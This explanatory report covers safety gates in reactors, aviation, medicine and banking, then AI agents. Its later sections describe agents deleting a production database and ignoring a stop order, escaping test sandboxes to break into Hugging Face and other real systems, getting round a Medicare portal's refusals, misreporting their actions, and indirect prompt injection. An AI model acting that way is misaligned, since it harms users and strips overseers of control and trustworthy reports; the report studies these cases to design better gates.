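| Reactor: automatic trip | Power, pressure and other readings are within limits | Typically four channels that vote | Technicians can bypass a channel for testing | At Chernobyl, operators had blocked some signals, and the rods at first increased the power |
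| Weapons: Minuteman enabling code | Someone has entered the right code | Launch equipment | None made public | Until 1977, crews already had the code |
| Medicine: drug cabinet | A pharmacist has approved the drug for this patient | Cabinet software | Nurses can open it in an emergency | At Vanderbilt, a nurse used the override for a routine sedative and took the wrong drug |
| Clearing: DTC's two tests | The buyer's debt is below its cap and its collateral covers the debt | DTC's software | Some charges and corrections skip both tests | A mistyped order passes if the firm can afford it |

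## How do these four fields admit AI into their own systems?

The gates described so far apply rules that people wrote down, such as a debt cap or a limit on reactor power. Machine learning instead trains a program on many examples until its outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes the resulting rule, so regulators have to decide what evidence to accept instead of a written one. Most of their answers are still drafts or cover only some kinds of AI.

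### Why a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network cannot provide the traceability between requirements and code that DO-178C, aviation's software standard, requires. Suppose a camera system must recognise a runway. In conventional software, a reviewer might find one line that detects two long straight edges and another that checks the angle between them. A neural network for the same job consists of a short program that multiplies and adds, plus perhaps millions of *weights*, the numbers set in training. Nearly every weight affects nearly every output, so no reviewer can say which requirement a given weight serves.

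Some of the standard's tests also lose their value. A single image may run almost every statement in that short program but show little about what the network will do with the next image. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, quotes a European study's explanation that the link between requirements and implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic". Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same test can also give different results on different days.

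The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with *learning assurance*, in which much of the evidence comes from the data and training instead of the code. Aviation Today (2021) reported that developers would have to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and that the network performs adequately on new data. They also have to define an *operational design domain*, the conditions the network is meant to work in, such as daylight landings on paved runways.

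Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. If a network fails on each independent case with probability *p*, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to fall below 5 per cent, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that a network misses fewer than 1 runway in 10,000 therefore need about 30,000 representative images without a miss. To show with the same confidence that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, they would need about three billion hours without one. Conventional software could not pass such a test either, but reviewers can at least read its code.

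### Draft rules in Europe and the United States

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels:

- **Level 0:** AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** AI helps a person to understand a situation or decide.
- **Level 2:** AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human involvement in real time.

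EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They contain general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA wrote them in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

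Manufacturers have not had to wait for all this, because by 2023 EASA was applying its earlier guidance to certification projects through *special conditions*. These are extra requirements for a design that the ordinary rules do not adequately cover.

EASA's concept papers set out its technical thinking before it makes rules. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of the third paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3, including operations in which the person responsible is somewhere else or not present at all.

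Manufacturers also need an agreed method of producing the evidence. The industry bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, are writing a joint standard for this, ED-324 or ARP6983. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development, and Zietsman gives December 2026 as the target. The standard's process is W-shaped. The first V covers designing and validating the model, and the second covers implementing it and verifying it on the aircraft's hardware. The second V relies heavily on existing standards such as DO-178C. EASA will probably accept ED-324 as a way to show compliance, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

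The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can test a fixed network and know that the aircraft carries the same one, but their test results may no longer apply if the network changes in flight. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both agencies as adapting rather than replacing existing safety principles, and predicts that approval will begin with narrow uses that engineers can check thoroughly.

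EASA also accepts that a good check of an AI's output can reduce the evidence needed about the AI itself. If an approved company uses an AI tool and verifies all its output fully and independently, the tool may not need its own qualification.

### Run-time assurance

*Run-time assurance* applies a similar idea to a machine in motion. Engineers let a learned controller operate, but only while a simpler and better-understood mechanism can still rescue the machine. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace it to the *Simplex* architecture, which Sha described in 2001. For a drone that must stay at least 100 metres above the ground, it could work like this:

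1. The learned controller chooses a command, such as a faster descent.
2. A monitor reads the drone's height and speed, preferably from separate sensors. It calculates whether the backup could still keep the drone above 100 metres if the learned controller stayed in charge until the next check.
3. If it could, the command goes through.
4. If not, a switch disconnects the learned controller and the backup pulls the drone up. The backup may fly less efficiently, but engineers have verified that it can recover from any state inside the boundary.
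5. Once the drone is well clear of the boundary, the learned controller may take over again. Without that extra distance, control could flick back and forth.

The difficult part is deciding where to put the boundary. Suppose the drone is descending at 10 metres per second, checking and switching take one second, and the backup can slow the descent by 2 metres per second every second. The drone falls 10 metres before the backup takes over, then 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres before it levels out. The monitor must therefore act at 135 metres for the drone to level out at 100 metres.

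This assumes that the learned controller doesn't speed up the descent in the last second before the switch. If it could add 3 metres per second in that time, the drone would fall 11.5 metres before the switch and 13² ÷ 4 ≈ 42 metres after it, so the boundary moves up to about 154 metres. Engineers need to know only the worst that the machine can physically do under the network's control, so they don't have to predict what the network will do. Because the boundary allows for the worst case, the monitor will sometimes interrupt a descent that would have been safe.

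A reactor's protection system does much the same for its control system. Both need a boundary that instruments can measure and a safe state to return to. A monitor with a faulty height sensor would fail as the 737 MAX's flight software did, by acting on one bad reading. The learned controller's own confidence can't replace reliable measurements, because, as Grosvenor and colleagues point out, uncertainty estimates tend to get worse in unfamiliar conditions.

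Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company makes a system of this kind, claim that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". Their sources are weaker than that claim suggests, since they include a proposed rule, concept papers, an unfinished standard and academic research, and they concede that these are not one certification regime. The themes in EASA's conference paper are assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics, none of which is a general requirement for an independent monitor with a backup. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found that run-time monitoring, formal verification (mathematical proof about a system's behaviour) and limits built into the design each meet only some certification objectives.

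### Language models in a simulated cockpit

Many steps in an emergency checklist are safe only after others have been completed. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models follow such an order when nothing forces them to. It simulates the cockpits of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, using rules from the manufacturers' handbooks. Its 73 tasks include engine failures, fires and landing gear that will not come down.

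The model plays the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates switches while someone else flies. It can read gauges and set controls, but it cannot simply declare that the engine is running. The engine restarts only if the model has met conditions such as the right fuel and ignition settings. Other rules concern safety, such as not restoring electrical power before a fire is out. If the model breaks one of these, the simulator carries out the unsafe action and records it without telling the model. In the terms used here, the simulator enforces the restart conditions structurally and treats the safety rules as policy.

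Twelve models attempted each task three times. They had no access to the emergency procedures, so the scores probably understate what a model could do with them. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal without breaking a safety rule.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks completed in all three runs | Runs with no safety breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
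| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

*The four best models and the weakest, from Yuan and colleagues.*

Across the twelve models, 296 of the 2,628 runs contained a safety breach. A gate on the switches could in principle have blocked those actions. But 1,584 of the 1,604 failed runs were incomplete, and in two-thirds of all failures the model achieved the most important goals and left some other required step undone. A gate can't supply a missing step, just as Schneider's monitor can't make a seller provide a service.

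The models were also inconsistent. A model that left out a step had often performed it in another attempt at the same task. In one run, qwen3.7-max misinterpreted a live electrical fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out, and treated it as harmless.

Yuan and colleagues also found that several models made the same mistakes for the same reasons, which sounded sensible as general aviation knowledge but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40 per cent of the time on the 20 tasks in the four types of emergency where these shared reasons were concentrated, against 80 per cent on a comparison set that was equally hard for the weakest models. If one language model checks another, both may therefore accept the same wrong reason. A check against the handbook itself would be more independent.

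### Approving changes in advance

A network that passes every test may need retraining a year later, and the retrained version is in effect a new product. Aviation already has a strict rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. Zietsman explains that a changed tool must be requalified to the extent that the change affects the original evidence, and that the company must prove an old approval still applies in a new setting.

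For medical devices, the FDA offers a more flexible arrangement, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks each could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

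For a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new make of scanner, provided the new version still detects at least 90 per cent of strokes in a set of scans kept out of training. If it detects only 88 per cent, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application if it wants the program to find tumours too.

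The plan should set the same threshold for every version. If it instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could take the program from 95 per cent to 85 per cent without any single update looking alarming.

These plans cover only changes to the device, but a program can also get worse without being changed if a hospital starts to treat different patients or adjusts its scanners. Zietsman also notes that a plan governs future changes, not the instructions that define what an AI system may do when it is first put to use. Nor does the plan check individual results, so it doesn't protect a doctor who receives a wrong answer from a properly updated program. In the terms used here, the plan is a certificate that covers a range of versions instead of one.

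### Reactors and nuclear weapons

In 2024 the NRC assessed where its rules fall short for AI. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the NRC expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. The assessment also lists cases where learned systems fail, including conditions that differ from the training data, rare inputs, and questions for which testers have no known right answer.

Reactor designers have another reason for caution, because copies of a network share all its errors. The earlier figure of about 4 missed shutdowns per million with two-out-of-four voting applies only if the channels fail independently. If all four channels ran the same network on nearly identical readings, they would tend to miss the same emergencies, and the rate could rise to 10,000 per million, the rate for a single channel.

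Grosvenor and colleagues report that the NRC anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed Part 57 rule for microreactors, small reactors that companies might install at remote sites. Autonomous operation doesn't require machine learning. Reactors have shut down automatically for decades, using limits that anyone can read. A regulator could therefore accept a reactor with nobody at the controls and still refuse to let a neural network decide when to shut it down.

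Governments have so far mostly issued statements about AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress adopted a policy in its annual defence law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Grosvenor and colleagues cite presidential guidance from June 2026 that requires AI in national-security use to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

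The statement by Biden and Xi is a policy that neither country can verify, because neither can inspect the other's command system. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system might still sort radar signals or rank the options that officers present to a president who has only minutes to choose. A human would formally be in control but would have little chance to discover that the software had left something out.

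### Banks and their models

American banking regulators have long had guidance on *models*, the statistical tools that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. The 2011 version called for documentation, independent validation and continued monitoring. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission by a company with a product to promote in this area. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

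A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The guidance therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that requests payments or a simple limit on the size of those payments, though it may cover a predictive model in the same system. GOLDAi adds that agents are still regulated, because banks must manage their risks under their general controls. The agencies have said they will ask for views on AI, but they had not published that request by July.

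The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, consulted in 2026 on twelve "sound practices" for adopting AI. GOLDAi reports that the Board recognises in its draft that some wrong actions by agents may be impossible to correct, and that people cannot watch every decision as it happens. The Board suggests that banks may need another AI to help with monitoring. GOLDAi objects that this still leaves open who authorised the action, and wants banks to require a recorded decision from outside the model before any consequential action. This is close to Ciappa's proposal, and GOLDAi's founder discloses a similar commercial interest and a pending patent. The objection is still sound, because a second model that watches payments cannot block an unsafe one unless it has the power to stop it.

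### Advice, a monitor or an approved range

Regulators and engineers in these fields have three main ways of using a component that nobody can fully explain. They can limit it to giving advice, surround it with a monitor, or approve limits on how it may change.

| Approach | Example | If the AI is wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit it to advice | Software that compares options for a flight crew | A person has to notice | People may trust it too much or have too little time |
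| Surround it with a monitor | A learned flight controller with a certified backup | The backup takes over at the boundary | Needs a measurable boundary and a safe fallback |
| Approve a range of change | A retrained program that reads brain scans | Nothing stops that result | Covers only changes foreseen in the plan |

AI that only gives advice is the easiest for regulators to approve, because the pilot's or doctor's existing certificate still seems to cover the decision. The FAA took this approach with an airspace management system it introduced in September 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues report that air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. But experience with hospital alerts gives little reason to think that people will reject advice at the right moments. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that people may trust a system too much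 or too little. Regulators who rely on human review should test how often reviewers catch planted errors, much as the FAA now wants evidence that pilots will notice a failure in time.

Where a monitor is possible, it gives the strongest protection, because it works even if the network is wrong and the person is distracted. It suits flying and reactors, where limits on height or pressure can define what is dangerous. It is much less suited to diagnosis, because no instrument can detect a misread scan, and withholding a result may do as much harm as giving a wrong one.

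GOLDAi describes a Financial Stability Board case study in which a bank uses AI to design a check rather than to act directly. An AI agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's fraud team reviews every rule before it takes effect. The team can spend a day testing a rule on past transactions, which it could never do for each payment. But if the team approves a bad rule, the bank will apply it to every payment until somebody notices.

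## Is it enough to instruct and train an AI agent?

NDTV reported that in July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a 12-day trial by Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI. Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

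The stated precondition for any change was therefore that Lemkin had seen it first, but apparently no software enforced this. The agent was working on a version under development, but it could also write to the *production* database, the one behind the live product, so the deletion went through like any other command. The agent's later explanation was that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own mistakes is also generated text and may be wrong. Lemkin also got a message from the agent that restoring an earlier version would not work. He recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

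Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company made three changes that do not depend on the agent following an instruction. It began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes Masad. It also made earlier versions easier to restore and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan.

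Something similar happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 23 February 2026. She connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post that quotes her account. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and when the software condensed it to fit the model's limited working memory, her instruction apparently dropped out. The agent began deleting messages. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on, and she had to rush to the computer it was running on.

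Yue's order to stop was only another instruction. A gate that required her approval before each deletion would have kept working, because it would not have relied on what was left in the model's memory.

### Barriers that were missing or gave way

In the summer of 2026, agents also caused harm where there was supposed to be a barrier. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in *sandboxes*, virtual computers that should have had no internet access. In July, agents escaped the sandboxes, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

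OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several failures. The sandboxes shared an internal service that could reach the internet and had flaws nobody at OpenAI knew about. Agents reached both the outside world and each other through this one service, so it was a common-cause failure. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

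People at OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, a team noticed an agent reaching the internet. In early July, the leaders who dealt with an outage of the shared service did not know how far the agents' communication had gone, and OpenAI restarted the tests after rebuilding the service.

The agents' training did not stop them either. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope", but continued. Another paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then resumed when another agent with no authority to approve it posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, but the rest carried on. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced attempts to probe beyond the limits of a task. The agents also rarely gave up.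 OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, its competitor Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied them. The models therefore reached the internet without having to defeat any isolation, and neither company was monitoring the runs closely enough to notice.

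The false statement in the prompt made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs, even after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a booby-trapped software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real computers ran the package. An unreleased research model stopped without prompting once it had evidence that its target was real, but by then it had compromised a company's application.

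Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had set out which systems were in scope, but a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, says AISI's prompt named the permitted networks and listed several forbidden systems. AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools. Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, such as trying to add malicious code to a public project. The sandbox worked as AISI had designed it, but it allowed the agents to do more than AISI had authorised.

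On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested data from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Officials explain in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the portal refused some of the requests and the agent found another way in. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Medicare's own barrier blocked those requests but did not cover every route to the files.

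The Australian government did not detect the intrusion, and OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, twelve weeks later, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

Better monitoring has not solved the problem. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. In August, the company had adopted a policy telling staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

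### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of overreach. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent posts a reply from the user's account, publishing sensitive code. In every task, the forbidden action is technically possible, but the agent also has an acceptable way to finish.

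Four recent models attempted each task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of them. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 at high). On matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority 23.5 per cent of the time under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, and 17.6 per cent of the time when someone had planted malicious instructions. Developers may have trained harder against planted instructions.

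Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. Asking probably helps, since the simulated user turned down improper proposals. But agents may also have asked more often in tasks where they were unlikely to overstep anyway.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) reported much higher figures. The study gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email.

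| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authority | Completed the task within its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

*Share of runs for six of the 13 models, from Cao and colleagues.*

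Llama-4-Maverick seldom overstepped, but it also seldom completed a task. The strongest models finished over 90 per cent of the time and often took the shortcut, although on 86 per cent of the tasks analysed at least one run succeeded without it. Ministral, a fairly small model, did best on the combined measure. As SmarterArticles notes, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. The results are compatible, because a comparison of four leading models could easily miss a trend between weak and strong models.

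Neither study measures how often agents overstep in everyday use, because both teams chose situations that tempt agents to do so. Cao and colleagues generally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden shortcut, which pushes the rates up. Half of those trial runs came from Qwen3.6-35B, which then recorded the highest rate. Some of the limits were unwritten professional norms, so an agent could cross them without disobeying any instruction. The team also checked 20 tasks by hand and judged the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent of them.

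OpenAI found a similar problem in GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. The model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Mint, OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent on hard tasks against the risk of unauthorised acts.

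An instruction can make agents even more persistent. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which publishes the real problems, and some posed as its staff. After researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report on andreyex.ru, describes the experiment based on both organisations' accounts.

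### The case for training and written rules

Prompts and training that work most of the time also make gates more reliable, though Ciappa dismisses them as "behavioral nudges". After the July breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such exercises. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The comparison changed both together, so it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

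Suppose a gate misses 1 in 10,000 bad requests. If better training and instructions cut the number of bad requests from 1,000 to 10, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 9.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The gain will be smaller if training removes the crude requests and leaves the subtle ones, which the gate is more likely to miss.

Training can also cover harms that nobody can write a gate rule for. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) gives the example of agents that handle technical faults for a company. The agent acting as coordinator has power over the whole queue of faults, but the rota assigns it only one. It therefore has permission to close another agent's case, but not the authority to do so. The company could narrow the permission to match each day's rota, but the coordinator might then be unable to step in during an emergency. The paper argues that an agent should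 respect its assignment "even when technically unconstrained".

The forum reply raises the same difficulty. A gate that blocked all posting would have kept the code private, but it would be useless to someone who wanted the agent to post a question. An agent can also do harm without a tool call, for example by giving bad medical advice to someone who follows it.

The choice of model also matters a good deal. Zhang and colleagues recorded their lowest rate, 10.5 per cent, with GPT-5.6 Sol and their highest, 26.6 per cent, with GLM 5.3, using the same framework and reasoning effort for both. Differences in training presumably explain much of that gap.

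Some developers also report progress from one model to the next. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" for prevention.

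Progress has not been steady, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse than GPT-5.5 in a comparable simulation, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The serious actions in that simulation included deleting stored data without approval and disabling monitoring systems, though OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. GPT-6.1 Astra then failed on scope. AISI also found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, although it had improved on another test. OpenAI acknowledges as a further limitation that models may recognise when they are being tested.

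Anthropic points out that only the newest of its three models stopped by itself, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

Training can introduce faults as well as remove them. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that training meant to make models resist malicious instructions caused the behaviour, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

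### What each approach needs from the other

A gate still applies when the model has lost an instruction, misread it or followed another agent's bad suggestion. Replit's case strongly favours a gate where the precondition is easy to record, as with deleting a production database. Training and instructions give an agent some grasp of what the user wants, and they can make it stop when an action is refused.

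That second contribution affects how well barriers work, because a barrier's failure rate depends partly on how hard the actor tries to get past it. The Medicare portal may have been adequate for academics, who would normally give up or send an email when it refused them. An agent that keeps looking for another route is much harder to stop, as were the agents that shared their discoveries at OpenAI. Training a model to stop and report a refusal makes every barrier it meets more reliable, including those that belong to other people.

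Training also needs to be backed by barriers. Anthropic's models had a false description of their surroundings, and better training alone could not have enabled them to tell reliably whether a machine was connected to the internet. A separately built gate may also stop unsafe actions caused by a flaw that every copy of a model shares, but OpenAI's sandboxes show that barriers can share a weakness too.

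## How are gates built for AI agents, and how well do they work?

A gate for an AI agent checks each tool call before outside software carries it out. Designers have to decide what to check and make sure that the action carried out is the one that passed the check.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose that a furniture shop's support agent requests a $4,000 refund for a returned dining set. The shop lets the agent refund up to $5,000 per order, only to the account that paid, and requires a manager's approval above $1,000. A gate could handle the request like this:

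1. **Complete record.** The software writes down the agent, order, receiving account, amount and currency, and rejects the request if anything is blank. It then calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if any detail in the record changes.
2. **Identity.** The agent's credentials show that the request came from the support agent and not from another program.
3. **Authority and limit.** The shop's rules let this agent make refunds, and $4,000 is below the limit.
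4. **Current state.** The order record shows that the customer paid at least $4,000 and has had no refund, and the receiving account is open.
5. **Human approval.** A manager has approved this exact record, identified by its hash, and the approval has not expired.
6. **Permission.** The gate issues a permission that works once, for this record only, within the next ten minutes.
7. **Payment.** The payment software repeats the checks, marks the permission as used and sends the money, all as one operation that nothing can interrupt.

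Most of these steps come from EBL-Core, a specification in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who work for a security company in Chengdu. They use the term *execution boundary* for the last point at which software can still block an action. In their design, approving a plan or a general request isn't enough, because an agent may fill in the recipient or the amount later.

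| Change after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| The amount rises to $4,500 | Refused, although it is under the limit, because the hash no longer matches |
| The amount falls to $3,500 | Refused for the same reason |
| Someone substitutes another receiving account | Refused for the same reason |
| The bank freezes the receiving account | Refused, because the recorded state has changed |
| The shop lowers its limit to $3,000 | Refused, because the rules have changed |
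| The agent sends the request twice | The second attempt fails, because the permission is used up |

After any of the first five changes, the gate has to check the request again from the start, which can cause needless refusals. In Wu and colleagues' example, the recorded state includes a version label for the whole ledger, so presumably any new entry, even one unrelated to the payment, would cancel a waiting permission. A busy shop would do better to record only the facts that matter to the refund.

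The last step is also hard when the money moves through another company's system. The payment might fail after the software has marked the permission as used, or go through before it has. The software can avoid this if the permission and the money are recorded in the same database, because it can then update both together.

### What the specification inherits

Wu and colleagues claim little novelty for the separate parts. They take refusal by default from existing languages for access rules, and the idea of treating a permission as a protected token from older work on operating systems. The principle that the agent must not control the decision comes from the reference monitor. Earlier work on agents already checked tool calls against fixed rules, and *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, another 2026 paper, had joined the final check to the action. Wu and colleagues claim to be the first to require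 all of this together for one exact action, in a single contract.

The contract has two layers of rules. A *root policy* sets conditions that nobody can relax in daily use, and an *operational policy* can only add restrictions. If the root policy allows transfers of up to 10,000 and the operational policy allows up to 9,000, the limit is 9,000. Evidence can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence counts towards approval.

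Wu and colleagues tested a small demonstration program for money transfers. It gave the specified answer in all 34 test cases and in 15 further checks on expired, altered or reused permissions. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. These tests show that the rules can run as written, but they involved no AI agent or attacker. Wu and colleagues do not report delay times or claim that the program is ready for real payments. They leave it to whoever installs the gate to make sure that money cannot be moved without going through it.

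### Writing rules for agents

EBL-Core leaves open who writes the rules and in what form. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing them. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning her son. The rule is triggered before any transfer and asks her to confirm if the recipient is not on a list of family members. A transfer to her son goes through without delay, but the agent can't send the money to a new colleague called Bob unless she confirms it.

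The system can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a preset action or making the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination isn't a gate in the sense used here, because the outcome again depends on a model's output.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the tool calls an agent may make and blocks everything else. A language model writes the first list from the user's task, before the agent reads any outside data, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This saves people from writing rules for every task, but a planted message could lead the model to propose a dangerous change.

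Progent therefore has a second check that involves no language model. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that the rules *P* allow. New rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Suppose the current rule allows refunds of up to $5,000 to any account. A new rule that allows up to $4,000 to one named account is narrower, so it applies at once. A rule that allows up to $6,000 is wider, because it would permit a refund of $5,500, and somebody has to approve it. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, makes the comparison without trying every amount.

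After refusing an action, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. By default it returns a message that ends with the instruction to "try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This helps honest agents recover, but it is questionable advice for an agent like the one that got round Medicare's portal, because it encourages the agent to look for another route. Stopping and reporting would be a safer default where the gate may not cover every route.

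### Keeping planted instructions out of the plan

Many attacks on agents use *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. A customer might end a complaint with "also send a refund to this account", and the agent may treat the request as part of its task.

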